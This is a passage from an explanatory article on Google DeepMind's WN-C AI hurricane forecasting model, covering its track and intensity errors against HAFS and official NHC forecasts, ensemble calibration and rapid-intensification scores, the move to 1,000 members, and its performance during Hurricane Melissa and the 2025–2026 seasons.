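WN-C had smaller average intensity errors than HAFS at almost all lead times in 2023 and 2024. The comparison covered 718 forecasts at one day ahead, falling to 216 at five days. Alet and colleagues also mapped the differences along each storm's path. WN-C's track forecasts were better than those of HAFS nearly everywhere, but HAFS fairly often had the smaller intensity error. The cases where HAFS did better on intensity showed no clear link to a particular ocean or to the distance from land.

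The team also found no significant correlation between a storm's actual wind speed and WN-C's lead over HAFS at one, three or five days ahead. WN-C's average lead therefore doesn't come from weak storms, which are easier to predict. But forecasters also have no simple rule for when to trust HAFS instead.

NHC forecasters rely heavily on consensus forecasts, which average several models, sometimes with weights based on past performance. Adding WN-C's ensemble average as another input to IVCN, a standard consensus for intensity, made the consensus more accurate at lead times of up to five days.

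### Is the ensemble as uncertain as it should be?

An ensemble should also indicate how far its average is likely to be wrong. The spread/skill ratio tests this:

ratio = √(average variance of the members) / √(average squared error of their mean)

The bottom half of the ratio is called the "skill", although it measures error. A ratio of 1 is ideal. If the members typically lie 100 km from their average position but the average is typically wrong by 150 km, the ratio is 0.67 and the ensemble is overconfident. A ratio above 1 means the ensemble is too cautious. The team also corrects for the ensemble's limited size, because an average of 50 members contains a little random error.

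According to a referee's comments, the paper's first draft described WN-C's calibration for storm positions as similar to that of ENS. If the two ensembles have similar ratios of spread to error and WN-C's errors are a third smaller, its members must also lie about a third closer together. Forecasters then get a narrower range of tracks without a greater risk that the storm will fall outside it.

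The ratio is an average, though, so it can be perfect even when an ensemble has serious faults. Suppose an ensemble always has a spread of 100 km, and its errors are 20 km for half the storms and 140 km for the other half. The typical error, √((20² + 140²)/2), is 100 km, so the ratio is perfect even though the spread can't be used to tell which storms are hard to predict.

Reliability diagrams test the probabilities more directly by comparing them with how often the events occurred. For example, the team took all the cases in which a model gave a 20–30% chance of winds above 34 knots and counted how often such winds occurred. WN-C's track probabilities were more reliable than those of ENS and GenCast, and its wind probabilities were more reliable than those of ENS. Even perfect reliability doesn't make a forecast useful, because a forecast that always gave the long-term average frequency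 would be reliable but wouldn't help anyone plan for a particular storm.

The paper uses Hurricane Milton, which struck Florida in October 2024, to illustrate such probabilities. The team ran WN-C retrospectively from 00:00 UTC on 7 October, about three days before landfall. In the forecast, the area with a substantial chance of hurricane-force winds was narrow, while the area at risk of tropical-storm-force winds covered the whole state. A referee wanted Milton's actual track on the maps, but the authors declined because the figure was meant to explain the output. They had also chosen the figure's single ensemble member for illustration, so the example is not evidence that the system is accurate.

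### Rapid intensification

Averages are a poor guide to rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. If 15 of 50 members strengthen a storm by 40 knots in that time and the other 35 by 10, the average rise is only 19 knots. That is below the threshold, but the ensemble gives a 30% chance of rapid intensification.

To issue a yes-or-no forecast, someone has to choose how many members are enough. A low threshold catches more events and raises more false alarms. Meteorologists often summarise the result with the critical success index:

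CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

In an invented season with ten cases of rapid intensification, two thresholds might give these results:

| Members required | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of events caught | Share of alarms correct | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 6 | 1 | 40% | 80% | 0.36 |
| 20% | 7 | 3 | 7 | 70% | 50% | 0.41 |

The team plotted WN-C's results for the full range of thresholds so that nobody could suspect them of picking a favourable one. In the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, WN-C often raised fewer false alarms than the leading operational models when both caught the same share of events.

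The same test doesn't cover rapid intensification that begins after the first day. Another referee's separate research offers some support. The referee had evaluated the live forecasts and found their probabilities of rapid intensification better than those of existing models, but the referee's report gives no figures.

Cangialosi and colleagues found that the official forecasts made by the NHC's human forecasters caught more cases of rapid intensification in 2023–2025, and had a higher CSI, than the individual models. WN-C was available for only one of those three seasons, and the NHC receives its ensemble average, which tends to obscure the forecasts of the members that predict the most intensification.

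### What 1,000 members add

In 2025, WN-C's live ensemble had 50 members. Google DeepMind increased this to 1,000 in 2026 to capture rare but dangerous outcomes. If an outcome has a probability p and the N members are independent, the chance that none of them contains it is

(1 − p)ᴺ

If an event has a 1% probability, there is about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605) that no member of a 50-member ensemble will show it. With 1,000 members, that chance falls to about 1 in 23,000.

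| True chance of the event | No case among 50 members | No case among 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | practically never |
| 1% | 60.5% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 37% |

The larger ensemble also gives finer estimates. Fifty members can only give probabilities in steps of 2 percentage points. With 1,000 members, an event with a 1% chance should appear in about ten of them, usually between seven and thirteen. The gain is smaller for common events. For an event with a 50% chance, the typical sampling error falls from 7 percentage points to 1.6, which would rarely change a decision.

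Whether this precision is worth anything depends on the user. Alet and colleagues measured it with relative economic value, which imagines someone who can pay a cost C for protection or risk a loss L. This person should act when the probability of damage exceeds C/L. The value of a forecast is then

V = (E_base − E_forecast) / (E_base − E_perfect)

where each E is an average expense. E_base is the expense without a forecast, when the best policy is always to protect or never to. A perfect forecast has a value of 1, and a useless one has a value of 0.

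Suppose that a port can secure its equipment for $10,000 and would otherwise lose $1 million in hurricane-force winds, which occur on 0.5% of the days in question. Never protecting costs $5,000 a day on average, and always protecting costs $10,000, so E_base is $5,000. With a perfect forecast, the port would pay $10,000 on 0.5% of days, or $50 on average. Now suppose a real forecast leads it to act on 5.4% of days and still misses a fifth of the storms. Protection costs $540 a day and the missed storms cost $1,000, which gives

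V = (5,000 − 1,540) / (5,000 − 50) ≈ 0.70

More than nine in ten of the port's alarms are false, but it still benefits greatly because protection is much cheaper than the loss.

The team found that users like this gained most clearly from more members. A user with a cost/loss ratio of 0.001 should act on a chance of just 0.1%, which a 50-member ensemble nearly always misses. At that ratio, the 1,000-member ensemble was more valuable seven days ahead than the 50-member ensemble was five days ahead. In one example from the first draft, the value rose from 0.5 to 0.7.

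The measure slightly overstates the value a real user would get. For each cost/loss ratio, the team reported the value at the probability threshold that turned out best in the test, but a real user would have to choose a threshold in advance. This applies to every model in the comparison, though a larger ensemble has more thresholds to choose from. Adding members can't correct a flaw that all four networks share.

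### The National Hurricane Center's figures for 2025

The NHC used AI weather models in real-time forecasting for the first time in 2025. Its science operations officer, Wallace Hogsett, told the National Weather Service that the center and its partners tested the tools thoroughly before using any for operational decisions. Forecasters then brought them into their work as they gained experience.

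The assessment by Cangialosi and colleagues is separate from the *Nature* paper but not fully independent, since Cangialosi and Martinez are authors of both. It does apply the same established procedure to every model. GDMI is WN-C's live ensemble average, which the NHC adjusts to the latest observation of the storm. These are the average track errors in kilometres, converted from nautical miles:

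| | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atlantic** | | | | | |
| GDMI | 49 | 77 | 123 | 207 | 321 |
| NHC official | 58 | 91 | 151 | 211 | 312 |
| HAFS-A | 84 | 133 | 198 | 269 | 334 |
| **Eastern Pacific** | | | | | |
| GDMI | 51 | 72 | 84 | 105 | 162 |
| NHC official | 51 | 76 | 97 | 144 | 207 |
| HAFS-A | 61 | 106 | 158 | 221 | 302 |

And these are the average errors in wind speed, in knots:

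| | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atlantic** | | | | | |
| GDMI | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| NHC official | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| HAFS-A | 10.7 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 21.8 |
| **Eastern Pacific** | | | | | |
| GDMI | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| NHC official | 7.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
| HAFS-A | 10.6 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 12.0 |

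Two days ahead in the Atlantic, GDMI's track error was 42% smaller than HAFS-A's, much more than the 29% reduction that averaging might explain. In the eastern Pacific, its error was about half of HAFS-A's at three to five days. GDMI was also more accurate than the official forecasts at most lead times, even though the forecasters could consult it. In the Atlantic, this advantage disappeared by day five, when a consensus forecast was the most accurate.

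The intensity results are closer. GDMI's largest advantage over HAFS-A was 21%, at two days in the Atlantic, which is small enough that averaging could account for all of it. HAFS-A was clearly better in the eastern Pacific at four and five days. The official forecasts beat GDMI at every lead time in the eastern Pacific, and the two were nearly equal in the Atlantic.

One season is a small sample, with only 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because GDMI wasn't available yet. The fifth eastern Pacific storm was Hurricane Erick, whose rapid intensification the NHC badly underestimated. Until late September, the live system also used the older, less accurate tracker.

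WN-C is unusual among AI models because it performed well on both track and intensity. ECMWF's AI model also had smaller track errors than the official forecasts in 2025, but it had essentially no skill on intensity, according to *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), a report by the Miami television station Local 10.

Rankings also change from storm to storm. Hurricane Erin's winds strengthened by 75 knots in 24 hours in August 2025. Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) reported that GDMI had the best track and intensity forecasts for Erin over the first three days. *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review*, from the weather website The Eyewall, also lists HAFS-A among the best models for Erin's track and HMON among the best for its intensity.

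### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa was the most important live test of the season. It formed in the Caribbean in October 2025, where the winds that would steer it were weak, and the models disagreed widely about its path. NHC hurricane specialist Brad Reinhart describes the forecasts and the outcome in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*:

| Date | Forecast or event |
|---|---|
| 21 October | The NHC issues its first advisory on Tropical Storm Melissa |
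| 23 October | With winds at only 40 knots, the NHC predicts a hurricane of 125 knots over western Jamaica |
| 24 October | The NHC predicts a major hurricane over western Jamaica; the position proves wrong by only 20 km |
| About 25 October | The NHC predicts a landfall at category 5, the highest strength |
| 28 October | Melissa strikes Jamaica with winds of 160 knots |
| 29 October | Melissa strikes Cuba as a category 3 hurricane |

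Melissa tied the Atlantic record for wind speed at landfall. Its winds had strengthened by as much as 105 knots in 72 hours. The storm killed 93 people, including 45 in Jamaica and 43 in Haiti, and caused $8.8 billion in damage in Jamaica, according to preliminary figures.

Google DeepMind says its model helped the NHC by predicting the storm's rapid intensification and its landfall in Jamaica. In the interview with Hunt, Ferran Alet says the model's confident predictions helped the center issue a historic forecast while the storm still looked weak. He adds that the extra day of warning allowed Jamaican authorities to make life-saving preparations.

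The NHC's figures support the claim about track forecasts. According to Reinhart, GDMI had the best track forecasts. It beat the other individual models by a wide margin and was about as good as the official forecasts or slightly better. The official track errors at five days were about half their recent average. Because the other models' forecasts differed so widely from one another, a forecaster who trusted GDMI had a clear advantage.

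The model did less well on intensity. Up to four days ahead, the official forecasts had smaller errors than all of the guidance, including GDMI, so forecasters did more than repeat the model's average. They may have seen individual ensemble members in which the storm intensified faster, or drawn on other models and their own experience of similar storms.

Neither Google DeepMind's account nor Reinhart's gives the share of the 50 members that predicted a category 5 hurricane each day. Those figures would show when the model's warning came and how strong it was, but they couldn't confirm the extra day, because that depends on what the NHC would have predicted without the model.

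### The 2026 season

GDMI was still ahead on tracks in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that, up to 6 September, it had the smallest average track errors of all publicly available models in the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific combined, and that it also beat the NHC's official forecasts. The data came from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief and another author of the *Nature* paper.

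A second season of good results makes it less likely that the model was just lucky with the storms of 2025. But these figures stop before the usual peak of the Atlantic season, around 10 September, and cover only the average track. The larger ensemble matters most for rare events, so testing it will require checking the probabilities from all 1,000 members over many storms.
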